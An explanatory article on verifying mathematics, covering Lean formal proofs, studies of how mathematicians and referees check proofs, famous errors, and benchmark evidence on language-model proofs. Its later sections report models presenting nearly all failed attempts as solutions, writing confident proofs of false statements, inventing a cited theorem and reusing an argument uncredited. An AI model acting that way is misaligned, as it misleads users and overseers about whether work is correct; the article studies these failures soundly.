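# Checking mathematics done with language models: by hand, by peer review and by formal proof

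## What does it mean to check a proof, and what does a language model change?

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must hold whenever certain assumptions hold, the most basic of which are called axioms. A statement becomes a theorem once somebody has proved it. Until then it is a conjecture, even if it holds in a billion cases, because the next case could still fail. Checking a proof means finding out whether the argument leads from the assumptions to the statement. A mathematician can read the proof or rely on experts whom a journal has asked to read it. Since language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude, which write text on request) became good at mathematics, people also ask one model to check what another has written. A computer program can check a proof completely if somebody first writes the proof in a language the program can process.

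The statement of a theorem is what it asserts, and is separate from the argument for it. A true statement can have a worthless proof. A flawless proof can also establish a different statement from the one people cared about, and this happens more easily than a newcomer would expect.

Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs, which mix ordinary mathematical prose with symbols and skip steps that trained readers can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, so a program can check the proof without understanding the subject. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points out that people could in theory do this checking by hand, but that there are so many steps that it is a job for a computer.

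### One theorem, two proofs

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. An informal proof runs like this:

> Let *a* and *b* be even. Then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*. So *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. Hence *a* + *b* is even.

The formal version below follows one in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the Lean project's textbook, with the steps in the same order as the prose. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software that people, and now AI systems, use to write and check formal proofs. Mathematicians use it more than any other proof assistant.

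```
def is_even (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, a = 2 * m

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (ha : is_even a) (hb : is_even b) :
    is_even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` marks `is_even a` as a statement that can be true or false. The pieces match up as follows.

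| Informal proof | Lean |
|---|---|
| A number is even if it is twice some whole number. | `def is_even (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, a = 2 * m` |
| Let *a* and *b* be even. | `(ha : is_even a) (hb : is_even b)` |
| To show: *a* + *b* is even. | `is_even (a + b)` |
| Then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some *m* and *n*. | `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha`, then `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` |
| The number whose double is *a* + *b* will be *m* + *n*, | `m + n` |
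| because *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). | `by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]` |

The labels `ha` and `hb` name the two assumptions. Each `obtain` line splits one assumption into a number and a fact about it. The first gives the number `m` and the fact, labelled `hm`, that *a* equals 2 × `m`. To show that *a* + *b* is even, the proof must supply a number and a reason why its double is *a* + *b*. The last line, which begins with `exact`, supplies the number `m + n` and, as the reason, a chain of rewriting steps (`rw` is short for "rewrite"). These steps replace *a* with 2 × `m` and *b* with 2 × `n`, then multiply out 2 × (`m + n`) using `Nat.mul_add`, a rule from Lean's library. Both sides of the equation are then identical, which completes the proof.

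That rule is the distributive law, *x*(*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz*. The prose proof also used it without naming it, and no reader would object, but a formal proof has to cite it. A research paper has thousands of unnamed steps, and some of them are hard.

Mathlib and autoformalisation reduce the labour of formal proof. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean, and people review each addition before it is accepted. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them instead of starting from the axioms. Autoformalisation is the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by an AI system. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an autoformalisation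 of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines written in 11 days. Formal proof was once limited to a handful of famous theorems, but it is becoming practical for well-equipped groups.

### Three questions inside the word "verified"

People who say that a proof "has been verified" may mean different things. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that the phrase conflates: whether the steps follow, whether the formal statement and all the definitions it depends on mean what the mathematician meant, and whether the result matters.

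In a formal proof, the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof, checks whether the steps follow. It accepts the even-numbers example. Fidelity, meaning whether the statement is the intended one, needs a separate check even in this example. The Lean theorem covers only the natural numbers, so it does not cover the sum of −4 and −6, although a reader of the prose version might well suppose that it does. If a typing slip puts a 3 in place of the 2 in the definition, Lean will still accept the same proof under the name `even_plus_even`, but the theorem will be about multiples of three. The word "even" in the name is a label for human readers, and Lean attaches no meaning to it.

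Informal mathematics has the same problem in a milder form, because a reader usually guesses what the writer had in mind. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) reprints a dialogue between a mathematician and a computer that Timothy Gowers imagined around 2000. The mathematician asks whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three of the form *a*, *a* + *d*, *a* + 2*d*. The computer answers yes, taking *d* = 0. This is literally correct but useless, because nobody counts three copies of one number as an evenly spaced triple. The mathematician has to go back and rule out zero.

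Judging whether a result matters includes judging whether it is new and properly framed. No journal would publish the theorem about even numbers, even though it is true and its formal statement is close enough for most purposes.

Kallel and El Louadi assign each question to a different judge: a machine checks the steps, an expert who knows both the mathematics and the formal language checks fidelity, and the mathematical community judges significance over time. They expect that as AI systems produce more claims, checking the steps will take almost no effort, while sorting out which claims matter will take more. Reading a statement will take an expert about as much effort for the thousandth claim as for the first, and they argue that software cannot take over this reading, even in principle. If they are right, even perfect automatic checking of the steps will not reduce the work left to people,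 which will grow with the number of claims.

### Who or what does the checking

Mathematicians value reading a proof themselves in large part because it can answer all three questions at once. A reader who follows each step also sees what the theorem asserts and where it might be useful. But readers have limited knowledge, time and patience, and a long technical argument strains all of them. In analytic number theory, Kontorovich's field, proofs fill scores of pages, and one wrong minus sign can invalidate the main result.

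In peer review, a journal or conference picks experts to read the proof. These referees judge the paper's importance as well as its correctness, and everyone else then trusts their verdict. Most mathematicians rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read.

Another language model can give an opinion on any of the three questions within minutes, but that opinion is also generated text and has no more authority than the proof it assesses. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that the proof assistant Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system, which is far more stringent than asking a second model whether an argument looks convincing. Yates adds that experts must still look at what the Lean theorem asserts. A proof assistant is by far the most reliable way to check the steps,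 but it does not settle the other two questions.

In serious cases, people combine these methods. For example, a model may write the Lean code, Lean's kernel may check it, and a specialist may read the few lines that state the theorem.

### Why fluent prose is weak evidence

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

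So incompetence doesn't explain the trouble with model-written proofs. The importance of the Riemann Hypothesis was already clear when Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper and no exposition for anyone to admire or distrust. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

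A student who asks a chatbot for a proof gets prose, usually well written, but no certificate that the proof is correct. The language model behind the chatbot is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. The chatbot picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the whole text back into the model, and repeats until it picks a token that means "stop". Developers train models further to reach correct answers, and current systems also use tools and revise their drafts, which removes many errors. But each sentence of the final proof is still there because it was a likely continuation of the text before it. The likely continuation is often a true step, but where the argument has a gap, it may be a phrase such as "by a standard compactness argument" in place of the missing step.

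In September 2025, Kontorovich used a simple calculation to explain why long proofs might be out of reach for language models. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it will get a whole 1,000-step proof right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. He doubted even then that this limit would last long, and it has not. Models now sustain very long arguments, especially when a proof assistant catches their errors along the way, so the calculation is a poor guide to what they can do.

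Kontorovich's other argument has held up better. He imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss it. In his view, raising the accuracy to 99.99 per cent would not help much, because he still could not tell which theorems were safe to build on. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people routinely act without certainty, and a reader who only wants ideas to try out may be happy with such a system. But it fairly describes the problem for someone who wants to spend years building one theorem on another.

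Kontorovich argues that readers can judge a human paper by the quality of its exposition, by whether the author uses the techniques in standard ways and handles the awkward special cases, and by whether the claims fit with what is already known. These signs let them recognise a brilliant proof even when its author is completely unknown. He is answering the objection that human papers also contain errors, so 99 correct papers out of 100 would be better than the existing literature.

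Polished writing used to be a useful sign that a proof was correct, because it was hard to fake. Writing forty pages that read like an expert's work usually took an expert, and months of effort. Authors also risked their reputations if they published a false claim. A polished proof could still be wrong, but polish and correctness tended to occur together. A language model has no reputation to protect, and it can produce forty pages in the same assured style with little human effort, whether or not the argument holds.

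Good writing is weaker evidence that a proof is correct when a language model wrote it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that 80 per cent of correct human manuscripts read well, and 20 per cent of incorrect ones do. Good writing then multiplies the odds of correctness by four, so a reader who starts at 50 per cent ends at 80 per cent. If 95 per cent of a model's proofs read well, correct and incorrect alike, the same reader stays at 50 per cent.

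The limited evidence on how model proofs fail suggests that neither fluent style nor confidence is a good guide to correctness. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that are "fluently wrong": a few unjustified claims support everything else, and the rest is in order. A reader who samples only some pages could easily miss those claims. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using models in economic theory, cites a test by Petrov and colleagues (2025) in which models received false theorems to prove. The strongest model they tested produced a confident "proof" about 29 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but *Theorist Toolbox* draws a lesson from such results that does not depend on the exact rate, which is that a proof needs a check that its writer cannot pass merely by getting the checker to agree.

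Readers may also be less willing to check a paper written with a language model. Kontorovich quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who says of such papers that "I feel far less motivated to read the paper properly", because a human author believes the argument to be true, whereas a model's text is only meant to be plausible. Careful reading is slow, and people have mostly done it on the understanding that the author had been equally careful.

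## How reliable are hand checking and peer review?

For most published mathematics, the only safeguard against error is still people reading the proofs. Authors reread their own work, a referee reads it for a journal, and other mathematicians read it later when they want to use it. Researchers have studied this process since the 2000s by watching mathematicians read proofs and by questioning referees and editors. The studies are small, and most concern either very short proofs or people's own accounts of what they do.

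### How mathematicians read a proof

To check a step in an informal proof, a reader often has to work out why it follows and judge whether that reason holds. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians think aloud as they decided whether short arguments in number theory were valid proofs. Each read up to eight arguments, and none of them did research in number theory. Seven of the eight began with the structure, identifying what the argument assumed and what type of proof it was, such as a proof by contradiction. If the assumptions were wrong, they rejected the argument immediately. Otherwise they went on to check the individual lines.

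Weber counted 225 occasions on which a reader met a claim that could be right or wrong.

| What the reader did with the claim | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after proving it | 15 |
| Accepted it after finding an informal reason | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples only | 19 |
| Accepted it on other grounds | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

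Readers accepted more than half of the claims without comment, which need not be careless, since a trained reader sees many steps at a glance. The 19 claims they accepted on the basis of examples are more surprising. One was that 3 raised to an even power, plus 1, always leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8. The reader calculated 3² + 1 = 10 and accepted the claim. It is true, and in seven of the 19 cases the example also showed the reader why the claim holds in general. But examples can mislead badly in number theory. For instance, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but not for *n* = 40.

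The readers who reached a verdict agreed with one another on six of the eight arguments. One valid proof, published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, contained a step that four of the eight readers could not settle in the time available. A five-line argument, supposedly by a student, divided the group. It tries to show that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*, and it goes straight from *n* · *n* = 3*x* to the conclusion. The conclusion is correct because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The argument never mentions this, although the step can fail for numbers that are not prime. For example, 4 divides 6 · 6 = 36 but does not divide 6. All eight readers saw what was missing, but they disagreed about whether the proof could leave it out. Five rejected the proof, with reservations, because they did not know which theorems the student could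 take for granted.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 research mathematicians a single argument in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement over whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found more agreement. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62 per cent accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39 per cent accepted one that consisted of a picture, but that more than 98 per cent agreed on the other three, accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument from empirical evidence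 alone. So mathematicians probably share a standard for conventional proofs with the steps written out, but the verdict on an argument with an unusual method or a debatable omission depends partly on the reader.

Eye tracking suggests that mathematicians do not look over a whole proof before going into detail, although Weber's readers said that they do. In a Loughborough University experiment published in 2012, hidden cameras recorded where 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students looked as they read six short proofs on a screen. A reader who skims first should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her recorded eye movements did not support this.

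The mathematicians' eyes also jumped between lines more often than the students' did, about 79 times per proof against 53. Most of these jumps were back and forth between neighbouring lines, and they were especially common where a step needed a reason that the text did not give. This seems to help in catching errors. One proof relied on the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does the same (9 = 3 · 3 is a counterexample). All the mathematicians rejected that proof, but only 55 per cent of the students did. Six of the mathematicians accepted a different proof, about the number *e*, and six rejected it.

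These proofs were short, and mathematicians might read a long paper differently. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked experts reading entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, also found negligible differences between people told to check a proof and people told to understand it. Mathematicians evidently read proofs well but can't accurately describe how they do it. This is a reason for some caution about the evidence on refereeing, because nearly all of it comes from interviews and questionnaires.

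### What referees do

A paper submitted to a mathematics journal usually gets one referee. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and collected 100 referees' technical reports. Editors said that checking a proof takes so much work that asking two people to do it would be wasteful, except for especially important results. Interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours per paper, but some papers took far longer, and one referee recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks. To limit this work, top journals first ask senior mathematicians for "quick opinions" on a paper's importance, and send only the promising papers to someone who will check the proofs (Greiffenhagen 2023).

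Editors do not agree on how much a referee should check. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 editors in March 2009 and received 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered the question about proofs, six wanted the referee to check all proofs in detail and five wanted some of them checked. One of the six added that, realistically, checking some was good enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3 per cent of referees do a good job of checking correctness (61.3 per cent at top journals and 42.5 per cent at middling ones). If each paper had one referee, nearly half of all papers would not get a good check. But these estimates are the impressions of a few editors, who see the reports and rarely learn what the referee missed.

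Referees say they read selectively. In a survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), summarised by Greiffenhagen, 54 mathematicians described how they referee. They differed in whether they checked every detail and whether they trusted certain authors. The seven mathematicians Andersen interviewed for papers published in 2017 and 2020 typically did not check every detail. They compared the results with what they already knew and looked closely at whatever seemed surprising.

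Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave much the same account and explained their reasoning. An expert who has worked on a problem knows where earlier attempts failed, so one of them would open a 70-page paper at page 37, where the difficulty had to be. Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes less careful. This approach is sensible when a referee has only ten hours, but it can miss errors in passages that look routine. One interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper closely and simply believed the second because it was very plausible.

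How closely referees check a paper also depends on the author's record. Most mathematics journals tell referees who wrote a paper, and referees check less when the author has published sound work in the same area for years. They check more when the author is a newcomer, is working outside their specialty or is known for sloppy papers. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the system would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a new PhD's paper gets. All the interviewees held that the author is mainly responsible for correctness. A referee who trusts a careful author is relying on checks that the author has already made. This shortcut makes little sense for a proof that a language model wrote, unless a person has checked it and is prepared to take responsibility for it.

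Referees seldom find an outright mistake. Far more often they find a gap, where they cannot see how one line leads to the next. At first nobody can tell whether the gap is harmless, the referee is missing something obvious, or the proof is wrong. After Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the referee Nick Katz emailed him questions for weeks. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had not noticed while attending an earlier lecture course on the proof. Wiles repaired the argument in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. Other cases are never resolved. One editor could not get anybody to comment on a paper, then learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found the error.

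One study suggests that refereeing is more reliable in mathematics than in other fields. Geist and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of referees using kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 0 if referees agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. A mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems, scored from 0.20 to 0.56. The average for four comparison cases in neuroscience and information science was 0.13. But these referees were judging whether to accept a paper, and those at the computer science conferences were allowed to say that they had not checked the details, so two referees could agree to accept a paper with an error that neither had found.

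### Errors that got past the readers

The best-known failure is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kempe published the proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Kempe used the fact that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. He removed such a country, coloured the rest of the map, and put the country back. If its neighbours already had all four colours between them, he tried to free one by swapping two colours, say red and green, along a connected chain of red and green countries starting from one of the neighbours.

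When a country has four neighbours, a single swap of colours is enough to free a colour for it. With five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, either of which keeps the colouring valid on its own. Heawood drew a map on which making both gives two adjacent countries the same colour. A reader who checked each swap separately would have found nothing wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken eventually proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with a computer, and they still used Kempe's chains.

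In a 2014 essay, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described serious errors in two of his own papers. One paper, from the early 1990s, laid groundwork for motivic cohomology, a theory that brings methods from topology into the study of polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. Voevodsky found the mistake only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A key lemma was wrong as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough, and Voevodsky published the corrected argument in 2006.

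In the other case, Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that the main theorem of a paper Voevodsky had written with Mikhail Kapranov about a decade earlier could not be true, but he did not identify the faulty step. Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they already accept. Referees say much the same about themselves. Voevodsky became one of the leading advocates of formal proof.

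The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture knew that they could not finish checking it. The proof, which Hales announced in 1998, combined some 250 pages of text with several gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After about four years the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations, and had no energy left to continue. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005.

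Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof, which he and a large team completed in 2014. During the project, in 2010, he and several collaborators published corrections to the original text, none of which overturned the result. So the referees had been right both to be nearly certain and to withhold certification. The proof was too large for a dozen people to check by reading, however competent they were.

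### What formalisation found in the longest proof

The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder test of human checking. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. The classification is a complete list of them. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. On 26 October 2026, Axiom released a formal proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean, which its staff and dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days.

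People had already found one large gap in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but part of the argument was missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in 1,221 pages. Formalising the proof revealed more errors, most but not all of them minor. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports 34 major logical discrepancies between the published arguments and what the formal proof required.

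The most serious one affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the theorem and a way around it. According to 虎嗅网, John Walter published the argument in 1986. It included the claim that a certain family of groups was closed, meaning roughly that the constructions in the proof never lead out of the family. The group PSL₂(49), which consists of certain 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements, is a counterexample.

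Rewording could not fix that. The Axiom team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, and proved a new theorem, building on Solomon's work from 1976. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) concludes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The error had survived for 40 years in one of the most important proofs of the twentieth century. The list of groups did not change, provided that the formal definitions match what group theorists mean, which is a separate question.

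Formalisation has also uncovered errors in smaller projects. Wheeler (2024), in *Article “Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof”*, relays a *New Scientist* report that Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité found an error while translating older work into formal language, and that it was quickly fixed. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, the start-up Math, Inc., which formalised Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, has systems that can find and correct minor errors in papers.

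Formalisation has exposed mistakes that generations of experts missed, even in famous proofs, which is a reason to distrust peer review. The theorems themselves survived, but this is weaker evidence for peer review than it seems, because nobody can complete a formal proof of a false theorem unless the proof assistant has a fault, so every finished project concerns a true theorem. People also choose to formalise famous results, which have had far more readers than an average paper. To estimate how many published theorems are false, somebody would have to try to formalise a random sample of ordinary papers and count the failures too.

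### Why theorems outlast faulty proofs

By the time mathematicians write a proof, they have usually tested the statement on special cases, compared it with similar results and formed an idea of why it should hold. If the written argument fails, that idea often suggests another way to complete the proof. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a fatal mistake that the referee had missed in a paper while reading the printer's proofs for the leading journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*. The author withdrew the paper, and two years later somebody else proved the same result.

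Important theorems also tend to acquire more than one proof. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that Solomon and others were part way through a complete rewriting of the classification. Mathematicians writing a second proof have to deal with every difficulty again, often by different methods, so they are unlikely to repeat a mistake from the first.

Reuse probably catches the most errors. Editors told Greiffenhagen that errors usually come to light when somebody, very often the original author, tries to build on a result or prove it in a new way. A false theorem eventually contradicts a true result. Suppose that each mathematician who uses a theorem has a 10 per cent chance of noticing that it is wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the error survives 20 users is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence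 is optimistic. The seminar groups that used Voevodsky's paper, for example, all trusted the same author and may well have skipped the same lemma. Even so, 20 users give far more protection than one referee, but a theorem that nobody has used lacks that protection.

Many published papers are hardly ever read again, so a mistake in one can stay there indefinitely. One editor's doctoral student was presenting a finished result at the blackboard when the editor saw that it could not be true. The student's own calculations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that was wrong.

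A new result from a language model has even less protection at first, because nobody has used it or proved it a second way. If the model also came up with the statement, people may never have tested it on special cases and found it plausible. And when the proof fails, there may be no author who understands the subject well enough to repair it. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, three had been retracted by 12 November because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and none of those three came with a Lean proof. The retractions were fast by the standards of the literature, but these papers were unusually conspicuous. Editors were complaining of "too many papers, not enough referees" before models began to add more, so many less conspicuous results may wait a long time for their first careful reader.

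## What mistakes do language models make in mathematics, and do readers notice them?

Even the best AI systems still write some wrong proofs at research level, though far fewer than a year ago. The newest graded evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which academic mathematicians test AI systems on problems that people have solved but whose solutions are not yet published, so that no system can look them up. In October 2026, thirty experts graded five systems' answers to ten such problems without knowing which system had written each answer. The strongest system solved nine of the ten and the weakest solved none (First Proof, 2026).

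Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Two or three referees scored each answer for correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher counted as a solution. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the models from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Models it uses | Problems solved |
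|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with other OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

All of these except GPT-6 Astra are harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and check or combine the results. ProofCouncil's harness improved its performance, but MerLean did worse than the model it was built on.

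A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the test therefore takes into account the burden of reading a wrong proof. Siege left five problems blank, and two of the five answers it chose to submit were wrong. Ten problems is also a small sample, so nine successes are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 55 to over 99 per cent.

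### The kinds of error

The referees' reports on the previous batch, from June 2026, describe the errors one by one. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems and received 39 answers. The editors rated five essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to twelve and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on research questions in general, because the organisers had dropped two candidate problems after a model reduced them to published results.

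Some answers contained false steps stated as fact. One answer to a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes had two false inequalities on its first page. A referee exposed them by rescaling. Multiplying every length by *c* multiplies the left side by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so each inequality fails for some value of *c*. Another answer, about sums of random variables, relied on a lemma that looked reasonable but was false, as the referees showed by constructing a counterexample.

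Errors of this sort tend to occur in the hardest part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the answers often handled routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. In one otherwise clear answer, about structures called matroids, the crucial step was a vague paragraph that referred to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works.

A proof can also leave out a case. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) reproduces an attempt by Claude 3.7, an early 2025 model, to find a factor with no zero coefficients for a given polynomial. The model compared two candidate factors and worked out what would follow if the same coefficient were zero in both. It then wrote "continuing this logic" and drew a conclusion about all the coefficients. The argument never dealt with the case where one coefficient is zero in the first candidate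 and a different one is zero in the second.

Bad citations can be harder to catch, because the reader has to find the source. For the problem about boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. A referee said the answer "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

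In other cases the model uses a real theorem that does not apply. Richard Schwartz proved that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The theorem depends on the fact that paper bends without stretching. A First Proof problem concerned a similar result for maps that do change lengths, and one answer applied Schwartz's theorem to those maps.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler mistake of this type in a problem about a random process. It cited a result as true everywhere, but the result holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. For example, almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, but 1/2 is not. The proof needed the result at every point, which was described in the text as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

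Sometimes a model gives a sound argument but answers a different question. One system proved a weaker theorem about the boxes that follows from standard facts and did not help prove the theorem the problem asked for. A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will accept such a proof, so it helps to compare the last line with the question first.

The user may make the first mistake by asking for a proof of a false statement. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) gave models competition problems altered so that the statement to be proved was false. One problem originally asked for a proof that a certain polynomial must have a non-real root, and the altered version asked for a proof that all its roots are real. The models should have objected, but they often supplied a proof.

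A correct proof may also present somebody else's idea as new. Three of the four answers to the Möbius problem were correct, and all three followed Schwartz's published argument. One adapted parts of the argument line by line, kept its labels B, T, D and H, and never cited him. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected this answer immediately if a person had submitted it. Citations had improved by October, but the referees still found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

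People can mistake a published solution that a model has found for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post, though the literature search was useful. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many cases are less clear-cut, because a model may recombine known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it.

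### How the errors have changed

In spring 2025 language models did badly on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's strongest school students. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues ran eleven models four times on each of the six problems. Two judges graded each problem, from a panel of four who had competed for places in national olympiad teams. The best model averaged about 30 per cent of the marks, and seven of the eleven got less than 5 per cent.

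The judges recorded the first error in each failed attempt. Faulty logic was the most common error, and the models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. Several assumed that a pattern in small cases would always continue, the mistake that *n*² + *n* + 41 illustrates. Their arithmetic was mostly good. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models presented all but two of their 264 attempts as solutions, according to the judges.

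The BrokenMath test, published that October, measured how often models go along with a false statement. It contained 504 altered problems, which an olympiad medallist had reviewed. GPT-5 did best of the ten models, with false proofs in 29 per cent of cases, and the weakest model reached 70 per cent. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5's rate was 21.5 per cent where it could solve the original problem and 47.7 per cent where it could not. False proofs were therefore more common on problems that were harder for the model, and a user who needs help with a problem is likely to find it hard too. Another model classified the responses, but it agreed with human judges on 95 per cent of a sample.

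Olympiad problems soon stopped being a useful test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It also reports that models still often produced supposed proofs of false statements taken from recent research.

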